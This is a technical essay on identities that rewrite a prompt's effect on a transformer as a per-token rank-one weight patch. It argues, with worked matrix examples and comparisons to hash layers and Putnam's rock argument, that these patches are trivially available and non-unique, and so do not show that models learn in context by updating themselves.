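# What algebraic equivalences between prompts and weight updates do not show

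## What the equivalences say

A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text that a user supplies. Since the early 2020s, several groups have proved identities in which a change to the weights replaces the prompt. These identities have much the same form. A transformer (the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models) produces exactly the same output with a prompt as it does without the prompt after some of its weights are changed by a stated formula.

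These identities attract attention because of in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with its stored weights unchanged. For example, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, found that a GPT model with 2.7 billion weights got 71.4% of the items right on a sentiment-classification test with no examples, and 95.0% with at most 32 worked examples in front of each item. The gain lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt, so *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls in-context learning ephemeral and memoryless.

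In most of machine learning, learning means changing the weights. A prompt can improve a model's performance without changing its weights, which many researchers find puzzling. The identities that rewrite a prompt as a weight change are true and seem to explain this, but their implications are much less clear.

### Blocks, the residual stream and steering vectors

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In the standard description, set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP.

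Attention moves information between tokens. For a given token, it computes how much each earlier token matters, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and writes the result to the given token's position. A prompt can affect the computation at a later token only through attention. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the block, then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W, adds a fixed bias vector b, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix W′, and adds a second bias b′.

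Attention and the MLP both add their outputs to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. The residual stream is the vector that the model carries for each token from layer to layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, it contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Researchers can also write to the residual stream themselves. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, to change its behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, which replaces the activation h at one chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. To obtain a v that steers a model towards using emojis, for example, researchers commonly average the model's activations over texts with emojis and over texts without, then subtract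 the second average from the first. Fan and colleagues used 50 texts of each kind.

The weights and v stay fixed, but the effect of v varies. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on everything the later layers do with the sum. Steerability, which is how far and how reliably across inputs a steering vector produces the intended behaviour, is often poor. Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 different concepts and counted a response as a success only if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Over all the strengths they tried, between about 11% and 23% of responses passed, depending on the model and on how they had built the vector. When α was too small, the concept did not appear, and when it was too large, the model no longer answered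 coherently. The workable range differed widely from concept to concept.

### The theorem

The most important identity here comes from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), which five Google researchers released in July 2025 and revised in June 2026. It concerns one block and one token, and it is easiest to follow in a simplified block where the MLP receives only the attention output and there are no skip connections.

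Let a be the attention output at the token when the context is absent. Let δ be the difference that the context makes to that output, so that with the context present attention gives a + δ. This δ is the context vector. (The context can be the whole prompt or just a part of it; in the second case the rest of the prompt stays in place in both runs.) Provided a is not zero, define

ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

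where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Then the block with weights W and the context gives the same output as the block with weights W + ΔW and no context.

The proof takes two lines, since aᵀa is just another way to write ‖a‖²:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = Wa + Wδ

Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

The right-hand side is W's output when the context is present. The rest of the MLP therefore receives the same input as it did with the context and returns the same output.

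ΔW is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers, Wδ, times a row of numbers, aᵀ, with a scale factor. Multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of Wδ, and the vector affects only the size of that multiple, through its overlap with a. A matrix W that maps a residual stream of 2,000 numbers to 8,000 neurons has 16 million entries, but 10,000 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it.

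A small example shows all of this at work. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Suppose attention gives a = (1, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. Then δ = (2, 0) and Wδ = (2, 0). The product Wδaᵀ has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and ‖a‖² = 1 + 1 = 2, so

ΔW = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]  and  W + ΔW = [[2, 1], [0, 1]].

Applying the new matrix to a gives a top entry of 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and a bottom entry of 0·1 + 1·1 = 1. The result, (3, 1), is the same vector that the original W gives when the context is present.

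At another token in the same text, attention might give (1, −1) without the context. The altered matrix sends (1, −1) to (2 − 1, −1) = (1, −1), just as the old one did, so the patch has no effect there. If the context also shifts the attention output at that token, the token needs its own patch. ΔW is therefore a token-patch, a weight change that reproduces the effect of a context at one token and must be recomputed for every other token. Other matrices would also work at the first token, but Dherin and colleagues proved that ΔW has the smallest Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squared entries, here √2), and they call it the minimal token-patch. They also proved that the minimal patch doesn't change how W acts on any vector at right angles to a, such as (1, −1).

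### Residual connections and real architectures

In a real block, the attention output reaches the rest of the model through the MLP and also past it, in the residual stream. Changing W corrects only the first route. In the example, the stream after the block should hold (3, 1) plus the MLP's output. Without the context, it holds (1, 1) plus the same MLP output, so it falls short by δ = (2, 0). Adding δ to the MLP's last bias, b′, corrects this. Dherin and colleagues note that this bias shift does the same thing as adding a vector to the activations, which is what steering does.

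The formula also has to change because the MLP in a real block receives the residual stream after attention has added to it, usually rescaled by a normalisation step. The vectors in the formula must therefore be the full inputs to the MLP with and without the context. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, worked this out for blocks that normalise before the MLP and extended the result to any token position and any block in the stack.

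Many recent models have no biases to shift, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, ICML 2026) identifies other parameters that can be changed instead. In models such as Llama and Falcon, a second rank-one change, this time to the output matrix W′, can supply the missing δ. Google's Gemma models normalise the MLP's output and then multiply each entry by a trained scale. Changing these scales can also supply δ, as long as none of the normalised entries is zero. Goldwaser and colleagues call the general requirement controllability, meaning that for any desired change in the block's output at a given input, some change to the block's parameters produces it.

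The same method works for a whole model. Patching the first block gives it the output it would have had with the context, so the second block receives the right vector at this token. Patching each later block in turn does the same up to the top of the model. The result is one set of patches per block, per token.

Identities like these are older than the Google papers. Dai and colleagues dropped the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, and showed that attending to examples then amounts to adding a matrix to the one attention applies when there are no examples. They interpreted the added matrix as a form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, and traced the underlying algebra to work from 1964. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that in this simplified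 attention a single added term can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly for every input, though changing the existing attention weights generally cannot. Dherin and colleagues don't need to simplify attention because they change the MLP instead, but their patch depends on the token.

### What "implicit" means

The proof describes no hidden process inside the model, although the Google papers' term for ΔW, "implicit update", could suggest one.

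When a model answers a prompt, attention at the last token produces a single vector, a + δ, which is (3, 1) in the example. The MLP multiplies this vector by the stored W. The model never splits (3, 1) into (1, 1) and (2, 0). Attention would produce (1, 1) only in a separate run without the context, which has not taken place. The formula for ΔW requires δ, so a researcher has to carry out that second run and subtract its vector from (3, 1).

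Goldwaser and colleagues' algorithm first runs the model with the full context and records the output of every block. It then goes through the blocks again without the context and computes, for each one, the patch that brings its output to the recorded value. For the next token it starts over, with the text generated so far included in the context to absorb. The exact procedure therefore cannot save computation, because it starts with the run it is supposed to replace.

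The comparison is even more artificial above the first block, where the run without context starts from the output of the patched blocks below, which already includes the prompt's effect. So in the upper layers a is generally not an activation from any ordinary run of the model, with or without the prompt.

As an analogy, a person holding a 5 kg bag on an accurate bathroom scale gets the same reading as they would without the bag on a scale set 5 kg too high. The equivalent mis-setting is exact and easy to compute, but nobody has changed the scale's setting. The Google papers use "implicit" in this as-if sense. Dherin and colleagues write that the weights do not change while the model generates a response, and that the output is the same as if they had. Goldwaser and colleagues list as a limitation that being able to compress a context into weights this way does not imply that a transformer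 runs the corresponding learning algorithm.

### Three inferences

The theorem is not in dispute, and the papers that prove it state some of its limits. But those papers, and others that build on them, also draw broader conclusions.

Dherin and colleagues suggest that the mechanism they describe may be why language models can learn in context, and Goldwaser and colleagues conclude that modern architectures "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context". This idea now appears in standard lists of explanations for in-context learning. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the low-rank MLP update, alongside gradient descent and ridge regression, among the accounts in which a model runs a learning algorithm as it reads. It also lists other kinds of account, such as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt poses,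 or attention heads that find and continue earlier patterns. The inference from "the output equals that of an updated model" to "the model learns from its prompt by updating itself" would be sound only if the identity favoured the updating account over its rivals.

Dherin and colleagues also draw a conclusion about steering. Because the bias shift is a vector added to the activations, they regard steering vectors and rank-one edits of stored facts as aspects of a single phenomenon, the weight change that a context induces. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and offers the theory as an explanation of why steering by averaged activations succeeds. An explanation of why a technique succeeds should also help explain where it fails. The steerability inference is that the identity shows which behaviours can be steered. It would then have to explain,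 for instance, why Fan and colleagues found surface features such as emojis and capital letters harder to steer than a warning or a persona, which is not what most people would guess.

The inference with the most practical appeal is that one fixed change to weights or activations can replace a prompt, but this does not follow from the identity, which gives a separate weight change for each token. Such a token-patch is useless as a substitute for a prompt, since every new token requires another one. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for a "thought patch", a single weight change for all tokens and queries, by averaging or fitting over the token-patches from a sample of texts. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) fits patches to a model's attention layers to stand in for the examples in a prompt. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026), which cites the Google papers,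 goes in the opposite direction and converts a weight update into a single vector that it adds at every token position, with nearly the same accuracy. Dherin and colleagues observe that their update depends on the token, and take this to suggest that in a general transformer no single fixed weight change can represent a context exactly. If they are right, a fixed patch is an approximation, and the theorem does not bound its error.

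## How little the proof needs

The identity is easy to satisfy, which weakens any argument that uses it to show that a model updates itself. The two-line proof doesn't depend on what the context says or how attention combined it with the token. It needs only a nonzero vector a and a target for the altered matrix to map a to, and any target works.

Let t be any vector with as many entries as Wa, and define

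M = (t − Wa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then, because aᵀa = ‖a‖²,

(W + M)a = Wa + (t − Wa) = t

The minimal token-patch is the case where t happens to be W(a + δ).

The blog post *Paper notes*, a friendly summary of the first version of the Google paper, remarks that the result becomes a bit trivial in one dimension, where W and a are single numbers. Suppose W is 2, and the attention output is 5 without the context and 6 with it. The patched weight times 5 must then equal 2 × 6, or 12, so the patch adds 0.4 to W. There is always a number that gives 12 when multiplied by 5, regardless of where the 6 came from.

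The 2×2 example shows the same thing. With W the identity matrix and a = (1, 1), suppose the context is a string of random characters that moves the attention output to (−4, 7). Then W + ΔW = [[−1.5, −2.5], [3, 4]], which sends (1, 1) to (−4, 7). The patch would be the same if (−4, 7) came from a different model's attention layer or a random number generator.

Dherin and colleagues present this generality as a strength. Their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights that a model has before training. It also holds for models that replace attention with a recurrent layer, an older way to carry information along a text. Innocenti and Achour extended the result without needing any new fact about what models learn.

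This generality is a problem for the first inference. A model generally learns nothing from a string of random characters, and an untrained model gains nothing useful from worked examples, but the identity holds in these cases exactly as it does for a good prompt and a trained model. It therefore doesn't explain why some prompts improve a trained model's performance. If the identity would hold however the model used its prompt, it gives no reason to prefer one account of in-context learning to another.

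### A layer that cannot learn

Dherin and colleagues state the theorem for what they call a contextual layer, which accepts a token with or without a context and returns a vector of the same size either way. Attention fits this definition, but so do functions that plainly do not learn.

One of these is a hash function, which scrambles a text of any length into a short, fixed number of bits. Programmers use them to check whether a file has changed. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which can be read as 32 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a layer applies SHA-256 to the context and token together and passes the 32 numbers to an ordinary MLP.

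This block cannot learn a task from its prompt in any useful sense. If the prompt holds ten worked examples, adding an eleventh replaces the 32 numbers with others that have no usable relation to the old ones or to the task. The block still has an "implicit update" for every prompt. Hashing the token alone gives a, hashing it with the context gives a + δ, and the formula turns these into a rank-one ΔW that reproduces the prompted output exactly. The formula fails only if all 32 numbers in a are zero, which in practice never happens. Adding the examples one at a time gives a sequence of updates, which can also be rewritten as gradient descent because that rewriting follows from the same formula.

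The layer could be even simpler, such as a lookup table with two rows that returns (1, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. If W is the identity matrix, ΔW is [[1, 1], [0, 0]], the same matrix as when attention produced those two vectors, so nobody could tell from ΔW which kind of layer was used.

The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* makes a closely related objection to Dai and colleagues' earlier identity for simplified attention. Its author points out that any attention layer can be rearranged into the form of a gradient update, so by this standard every transformer performs gradient descent. The post compares this to calling a rock in a pipe a utility optimiser. Its author is less critical of experiments in which researchers trained small models and checked what the models had computed, because those experiments could have had a different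 result.

### Controllability

In the later Google paper, Goldwaser and colleagues come close to stating the objection as a definition. They split controllability into two properties. A function is input-controllable if, for any two nonzero inputs, some change to its parameters makes it return for the first input what it previously returned for the second. It is output-controllable if, for any nonzero input and any vector, some change to its parameters adds exactly that vector to its output for that input. Their main theorem guarantees a perfect patch for any context if an MLP block has an input-controllable inner function and an output-controllable outer function, as long as the activations involved are not zero.

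Neither definition involves a context. Both cover every possible vector, so the theorem assumes that the block's parameters can produce any change at a single input. A prompt's effect on the block is one such change, and therefore the parameters can produce it. The paper's work is to show that particular architectures satisfy this assumption, which takes some care. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router weights the outputs of several MLPs, so the patch has to divide δ by the sum of the router's weights before applying it to each MLP.

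GPT-J uses parallel blocks, in which attention and the MLP read the same input and the block adds both outputs to the residual stream. The MLP never receives its own block's attention output, so in the first block, where the input is just the token itself, the MLP computes the same thing with or without a prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues still prove that a patch exists, by changing the MLP's output parameters so that the MLP supplies everything the context had added through attention. The existence of a patch is therefore not evidence that an MLP adapts to the context, because a patch exists even for an MLP that the context never reached.

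### The numerical checks

Both Google papers also report experiments, in which the patched and prompted models agree very closely. Dherin and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the values of linear functions from examples in its prompt. At each checkpoint during training, they computed its error with the examples and then with the patch instead, and the two error curves coincide. In a ten-layer model, the patched and prompted outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶.

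Goldwaser and colleagues gave the billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 short writing tasks, such as a weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot. They recomputed the patches for every token and compared the patched model's next token with the original's. When the two tokens differed, they recorded the mismatch and continued from the original model's token.

In float32, a number format with about seven significant digits, the two models chose identical tokens. In bfloat16, which has two or three significant digits, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens. The errors came from the step that corrects Gemma's residual stream, which divides by the entries of the MLP's normalised output, some of which are close to zero. Goldwaser and colleagues then made most of the correction in a weight matrix and left a small remainder for the division, which raised agreement to 100%. Falcon-7B, which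 has no normalisation at that point, matched perfectly in bfloat16 without this repair. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

These results help anyone who wants to compute patches by showing which formulas stay accurate despite rounding, but they do not test a hypothesis about how Gemma uses its prompt. The algorithm computes each patch to reproduce an output it has already recorded, and the theorem guarantees that such a patch exists. A mismatch could only have come from rounding, a zero in a denominator or a mistake in the code. In float32, rounding alone would produce an error of around 10⁻⁶.

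One prompt, for example, asked for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter "e", and Gemma did not follow the constraint. The patched model reproduced this output too. The patch captured the prompt's effect as fully as it did for any other prompt, even though the original model had failed to do what the prompt asked.

A test that could fail would compute a patch at one token and then apply it at others. Goldwaser and colleagues report that doing this naively does not work, because the patch does not account for the new tokens' own attention values.

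### A block with no exact patch

Goldwaser and colleagues have a reply to the charge of triviality, because they prove that the identity fails for a block that normalises the MLP's output and then multiplies it by fixed scales.

The normalisation here, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a vector with d entries comes out with length √d. Multiplying each entry by a fixed scale then gives a length of at most √d times the largest scale (in absolute value). Any two possible outputs are therefore at most 2√d times the largest scale apart. A patch has to shift the MLP's output by δ to make up for what is missing from the residual stream. But δ comes from attention, which has its own weights, so its length can exceed this bound. When it does, no change to the MLP's earlier weights can produce the required shift.

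With two entries and both scales equal to 1, every output has length √2, or about 1.41, and no two outputs are more than 2.83 apart, so a δ of (5, 0) is impossible. Shorter shifts usually fail too. If the MLP's output was (1, 1) and δ is (2, 0), the patched MLP would have to output (3, 1), which is impossible because its length is 3.16.

This does show that the theorem has some content. It is a claim about which parameters a block has and where they sit, and it could be false for a given design, although Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real architecture has a design for which it fails. It is much less clear that this content has anything to do with learning, because controllability and in-context learning can each occur without the other. Suppose that patches were not allowed to change the output scales of a trained Gemma model. Every output would stay the same, with and without prompts,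 so the model would learn in context exactly as well as before, but in general its MLPs would no longer have exact patches. The hash layer, by contrast, has an exact patch for every prompt but does not learn at all.

Dherin and colleagues suggest that the MLP is a natural place to store what the context adds. They contrast it with the existing attention weights, which Chen and colleagues found generally cannot absorb a prompt exactly. However, Chen and colleagues wanted one change that works for every input, while the MLP patch has to work for only one token. Attention weights can do this easier task just as well. With the whole context removed, a token can attend only to itself, so attention's last step multiplies a single known vector by an output matrix. Unless that vector is zero, the formula for M gives a change to the output matrix that restores the attention output exactly. This change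 would also work in the block with fixed scales, because the residual stream would then need no further correction.

### Facts about the context vector

A better reply is to grant that the rewriting is trivial and point to δ, the change a context makes to the attention output. The size of δ, and whether its direction is the same at different tokens, depend on the particular trained model and differ between attention and a hash function. Dherin and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that some contextual layers may be better than others at providing useful weight changes. The 2026 version of their paper compares the sizes of the updates that attention and recurrent layers produce.

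This seems right, but researchers can study δ without turning it into a weight change, because the patch adds no information to a, δ and W. For example, the Frobenius norm of the minimal token-patch is ‖Wδ‖ / ‖a‖, so comparing the sizes of updates means comparing how far the context moves the MLP's input after multiplication by W, relative to the size of a.

In one experiment, Dherin and colleagues added examples to the prompt one at a time and measured how much ΔW changed at each step. Averaged over 100 trials, the changes shrank towards zero, as they would when gradient descent converges. But attention outputs a weighted average over the tokens it reads, and when the weights are fairly even, an extra item moves an average of 50 items much less than it moves an average of five. The changes should therefore shrink even in an untrained model whose attention is roughly uniform, so the shrinkage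 is weak evidence of learning. The hash layer's updates would not shrink. That is a real difference between the two layers, but it is visible in their outputs without computing a patch.

The other experiment compares the patch with real fine-tuning, and the 2026 version presents it as an answer to the worry that the updates are only an algebraic coincidence. Dherin and colleagues took a one-block transformer trained on linear functions and gave it a function it had not seen. For each number of examples, they computed the test error with the corresponding ΔW. For comparison, they fine-tuned the MLP's weight matrix on the same examples, with one gradient descent step per example, and computed the test error of that model. Both errors fell in similar ways. By the theorem, though, the error with ΔW is the error of the unaltered model with the examples in its prompt, so both curves can be computed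 without ΔW. The experiment therefore compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on a simple task, where we should expect both methods to improve with more examples.

A trivial reformulation can still be convenient. Goldwaser and colleagues imagine a "context compiler" that would work through any architecture and produce the right patches automatically, and the search for fixed patches starts from token-patches. If something useful comes of this, that would be a reason to use the weight form, but it would not make the weight form a description of what the model does.

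### What the papers claim about mechanism

The Google researchers concede much of this. Goldwaser and colleagues state that equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs the learning algorithm, and they call their framework a descriptive lens on the effect of context at each token. In the 2026 version of their paper, Dherin and colleagues describe the patched run as a different computation that the hardware never performs, and they treat the context vector as a device for analysis. They also acknowledge that matching the MLP's internal values trivially guarantees the equivalence.

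The headline claim has also become weaker. In the July 2025 abstract, Dherin and colleagues argued that "this simple mechanism may be the reason why LLMs can learn in context". In the revised abstract, they say only that the mechanism may help explain this ability. Google's web page for the paper still has the older wording.

The weaker claim is defensible if read modestly. The identity explains part of the puzzle about in-context learning, which is how a model with fixed weights could behave as if someone had retrained it. A change in a layer's input can always have the same effect, at that input, as a change in its weights. The identity does not explain why the change in input helps, and any learning would have to be found in that explanation. The papers sometimes claim more than this. Goldwaser and colleagues write that the weight shifts are "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because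 they can take the form of gradient steps, but the hash layer's updates can take that form too.

### Rocks and automata

Philosophers have had a similar debate about when a physical object carries out a computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out a proof that Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B, and a rock is in a slightly different physical state in each of the seven minutes between 12:00 and 12:07. If we label the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does.

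Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, the rock would also have to make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise. The same reply applies to the token-patch. Like Putnam's labels, it is worked out after the answer is known, and it matches the prompted model at only one token. If a model had really updated itself to do a task, its new weights would also give the right results for other queries.

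But the theorem supplies a patch for every context and every token, so in a sense it covers the circumstances that did not arise. Chalmers considers a comparable repair to Putnam's argument. If an object keeps a record of every input it has received, and contains a part that can be set to any of many positions and stays there, then it implements every automaton with the right inputs and outputs, even under the stricter rule. A device that always outputs zero would then count as running an elaborate test for prime numbers that also always outputs zero. Chalmers responds by requiring internal structure, so that separate parts of the automaton correspond to separate parts of the object and interact in the same way. A separate patch for each token and context has no such structure, which is why the hash layer can have these patches too.

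The same problem arises in interpretability research, where a common method is to look for a map from a network's internal activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The standard test of a map is to swap an internal value for its counterpart from another input and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They also found maps that passed this test 100% of the time for untrained language models with random weights, on a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence.

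Their remedy is to limit the maps, though they know of no principled way to choose the limit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise defines implementation relative to a suitable class of translations, and it gives an example where a restricted class was enough. A network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both differing, and researchers recovered the expected algorithm by only rotating the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so knowing how complex a map had to be was more informative than knowing that one existed. For patches, a comparable limit would be to require a single weight change to work across many tokens and queries. The identity does not guarantee that such a change exists, and a particular model might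 fail this requirement.

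## Why the equivalent update is not unique

If one exact token-patch exists, so do infinitely many others. They all reproduce the context's effect at one token but give different results at other tokens. The identity therefore doesn't show which of them, if any, describes what the prompt did to the model.

A patch M must satisfy Ma = b, where b = Wδ is the required change in W's output. If W has m rows and d columns, M has md entries. Each row of M, multiplied by a, must give one entry of b. Because a is not zero, this determines one number in the row once the other d − 1 are chosen, so m(d − 1) numbers remain free. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and 2,000 columns, Ma = b fixes 8,000 numbers and leaves 15,992,000 free.

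In the 2×2 example, a = (1, 1) and b = (2, 0), so there are four entries, two equations and two free numbers. Here are three of the solutions, with what each adds to W's output at the original token and at a token where attention gives (1, −1):

| Patch | Adds at (1, 1) | Adds at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| [[2, 0], [0, 0]] | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| [[0, 2], [0, 0]] | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

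Any two of these patches agree only at multiples of (1, 1). Which one is right at (1, −1) depends on what the context does there. If the context also shifts the attention output by (2, 0) at that token, then [[2, 0], [0, 0]] is right at both tokens, and the minimal token-patch, [[1, 1], [0, 0]], is wrong at the second. If the context has no effect at the second token, the minimal patch is right at both. The context's effect at the first token is consistent with either case. In general, we can choose any input that is not a multiple of a, and any output for it, and some patch will give that output while still reproducing the context's effect at a.

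Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that adding any matrix that sends a to zero gives another valid patch. They call this general form unnatural because the extra matrix is arbitrary and usually raises the rank. They therefore consider only rank-one patches and prove that these are exactly the matrices bwᵀ/(wᵀa), where w is any vector with wᵀa ≠ 0. But w is also arbitrary. The three patches in the table are all rank-one, with w equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

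### Where to put the update

The count so far covers a single matrix in a single block, but there is also a choice of which blocks to update. The algorithm of Goldwaser and colleagues makes every block's output match the prompted run. The earlier blocks don't have to match, because only the last block's output determines the next token. In theory, updating the last block alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context.

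Goldwaser and colleagues tested patches that started at later and later blocks. Patching only the last block made the outputs less accurate because of numerical problems, but patching the last few was enough for good results. In the numerically stable version of the method, patching fewer blocks made the changes to the weight matrices smaller and the changes to the scale vectors larger. The vector changes were larger by several orders of magnitude, so the smallest update overall came from starting early. If we read a patch as a record of where the model learned, then for the same prompt and output, the learning happened throughout the model according to one patch and in the last few blocks according to another.

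Several changes within a block can supply the δ missing from the residual stream. Suppose δ is (2, 0) at one token, and the MLP's last step receives (1, 1) at that token and (−1, 1) at another. The three changes below all add δ at the first token but differ at the second. A bias shift adds (2, 0) there too. A rank-one change to the output matrix adds δ in proportion to the overlap with (1, 1), so it adds nothing at the second token. A change to the scales acts on each entry separately and adds (−2, 0) there.

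The update can also be built up in different orders. Dherin and colleagues derive their gradient-descent sequence by starting with no context and adding tokens one at a time. In an appendix, they instead start with the full context and absorb its tokens into the weights one at a time, from first to last, until no context is left. Suppose a two-token context moves the attention output from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and its second token alone would move it to (1, 0). Absorbing the tokens one by one turns the identity matrix into [[3, 0], [0.5, 0.5]], whereas the minimal patch gives [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. Both matrices send (1, 1) to (3, 1), but the first sends (1, −1) to (3, 0), while the second leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

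Both procedures can be written as gradient descent if the loss can be a different linear function of the weights at each step, because a linear loss can produce any step. Dherin and colleagues use such losses for the first procedure, but remark that the second can't in general be represented as gradient updates. The gradient-descent form is therefore no reason to prefer one sequence of updates to the other.

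Adding a vector to the activations instead of changing the weights doesn't restore uniqueness if the later layers ignore some directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument about steering. To a first approximation, a steering vector v changes the model's output scores by Jv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each score to each activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the scores by the same amount under this approximation. However, J varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to satisfy this equation for every prompt, and the proof doesn't establish that such a vector exists in real models.

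Their experiments support a looser version of the claim. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality, and then added random unit vectors at right angles to each steering vector. The average standardised difference in trait scores was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they count as negligible. This is fairly weak evidence, because a random direction among thousands is unlikely to matter much, and two vectors will produce similar scores if neither has much effect. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors built by different methods pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but produced similar scores. This may be because many directions can steer sentiment, or because neither vector steered it well.

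### Reasons for choosing one

Goldwaser and colleagues write that "infinitely many updates can enforce output equivalence", and they give reasons for the ones they use. They prefer rank-one patches because they are the smallest kind of change to a matrix and the easiest to interpret. They spread the update over the layers to keep the change to each layer small. They prefer changing matrices to changing scale vectors, partly for numerical stability and partly because a matrix change affects only inputs that overlap with a particular direction.

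These reasons are sensible for someone who has to compute a patch, but they are weak evidence about the model. We can't choose between the patches in the table by preferring rank one. Spreading the update may or may not make it smaller overall, depending on how we add up the sizes of the matrix and vector changes, since one grew and the other shrank in the layer tests. In preferring specific changes, we assume that the context has little effect at tokens unlike the current one. That may be true of a stray fact in a prompt, but an instruction to answer in French affects almost every token.

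### Is the minimal patch special?

Dherin and colleagues proved that the minimal token-patch is unique, but its uniqueness depends on what has to match, how we measure the patch's size and how we write down the model.

The theorem covers patches that give the MLP's neurons exactly the inputs they had with the context, but the block's output can be the same even when those inputs differ. Suppose the MLP uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a neuron's input is −1 without the context and −3 with it. The neuron outputs zero in both cases. The minimal patch still changes that neuron's row of W to turn −1 into −3, although leaving the row alone would give a smaller patch with the same output.

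The choice of norm matters more. The Frobenius norm weights every entry of M equally, but we could weight them differently. Let G be a symmetric, positive definite matrix, meaning that xᵀGx is positive for every nonzero x. We can then define the squared size of M as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of MG⁻¹Mᵀ. When G is the identity matrix, this is the squared Frobenius norm.

To find the smallest M with Ma = b, let S be the square root of G, so that SS = G, and let N = MS⁻¹. The size of M is then the Frobenius norm of N, and the condition becomes N(Sa) = b. By the ordinary formula, the smallest such N is b(Sa)ᵀ/‖Sa‖². Multiplying by S on the right gives

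M = baᵀG / (aᵀGa)

This is the rank-one patch with w = Ga. If the dot product of w and a is positive, some positive definite G satisfies Ga = w. If it is negative, we can replace w with −w, which gives the same patch. Every rank-one patch is therefore the smallest patch in some weighted norm.

For example, G = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] makes [[2, 0], [0, 0]] the minimal patch. The inverse of G is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], so the squared size of M under this norm is the total squared change that M makes to the output at the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1). If a model mostly received those two inputs, minimizing this norm would be a reasonable way to look for the least disruptive patch. The Frobenius norm is the equivalent choice when inputs are spread evenly over all directions.

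Even with the Frobenius norm fixed, the minimal patch depends on how we write down the model. In many models, a normalisation step before the MLP multiplies each entry of its output by a trained scale. If we multiply each column of W by the corresponding scale and set the scales to 1, the model computes exactly the same function. Engineers do this routinely. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with four-bit numbers, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a paper on training models collaboratively, both absorb the scales into neighbouring matrices. *DOTResize* (2025), which shrinks models by merging neurons, relies on the same conversion.

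In Innocenti and Achour's formula, the vector that enters W includes the scale, so folding the scale into W changes the patch. Suppose the normalised vector is (1, 1) without the context and (1, −1) with it, the scales are 2 and 1, and W is the identity matrix. The vector entering W is then (2, 1) without the context and (2, −1) with it, and the minimal patch is [[0, 0], [−0.8, −0.4]]. Folding the scales into W changes W to [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. The vector entering it without the context is then (1, 1), and the minimal patch is [[0, 0], [−1, −1]].

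Both patched models return the required output, (2, −1), at this token. At a token whose normalised vector is (−1, 1), both unpatched models return (−2, 1). The first patch adds 1.2 to the bottom entry of this output, and the second adds nothing. Two models that behave identically on every input can therefore have different minimal updates, and those updates can have different effects at other tokens.

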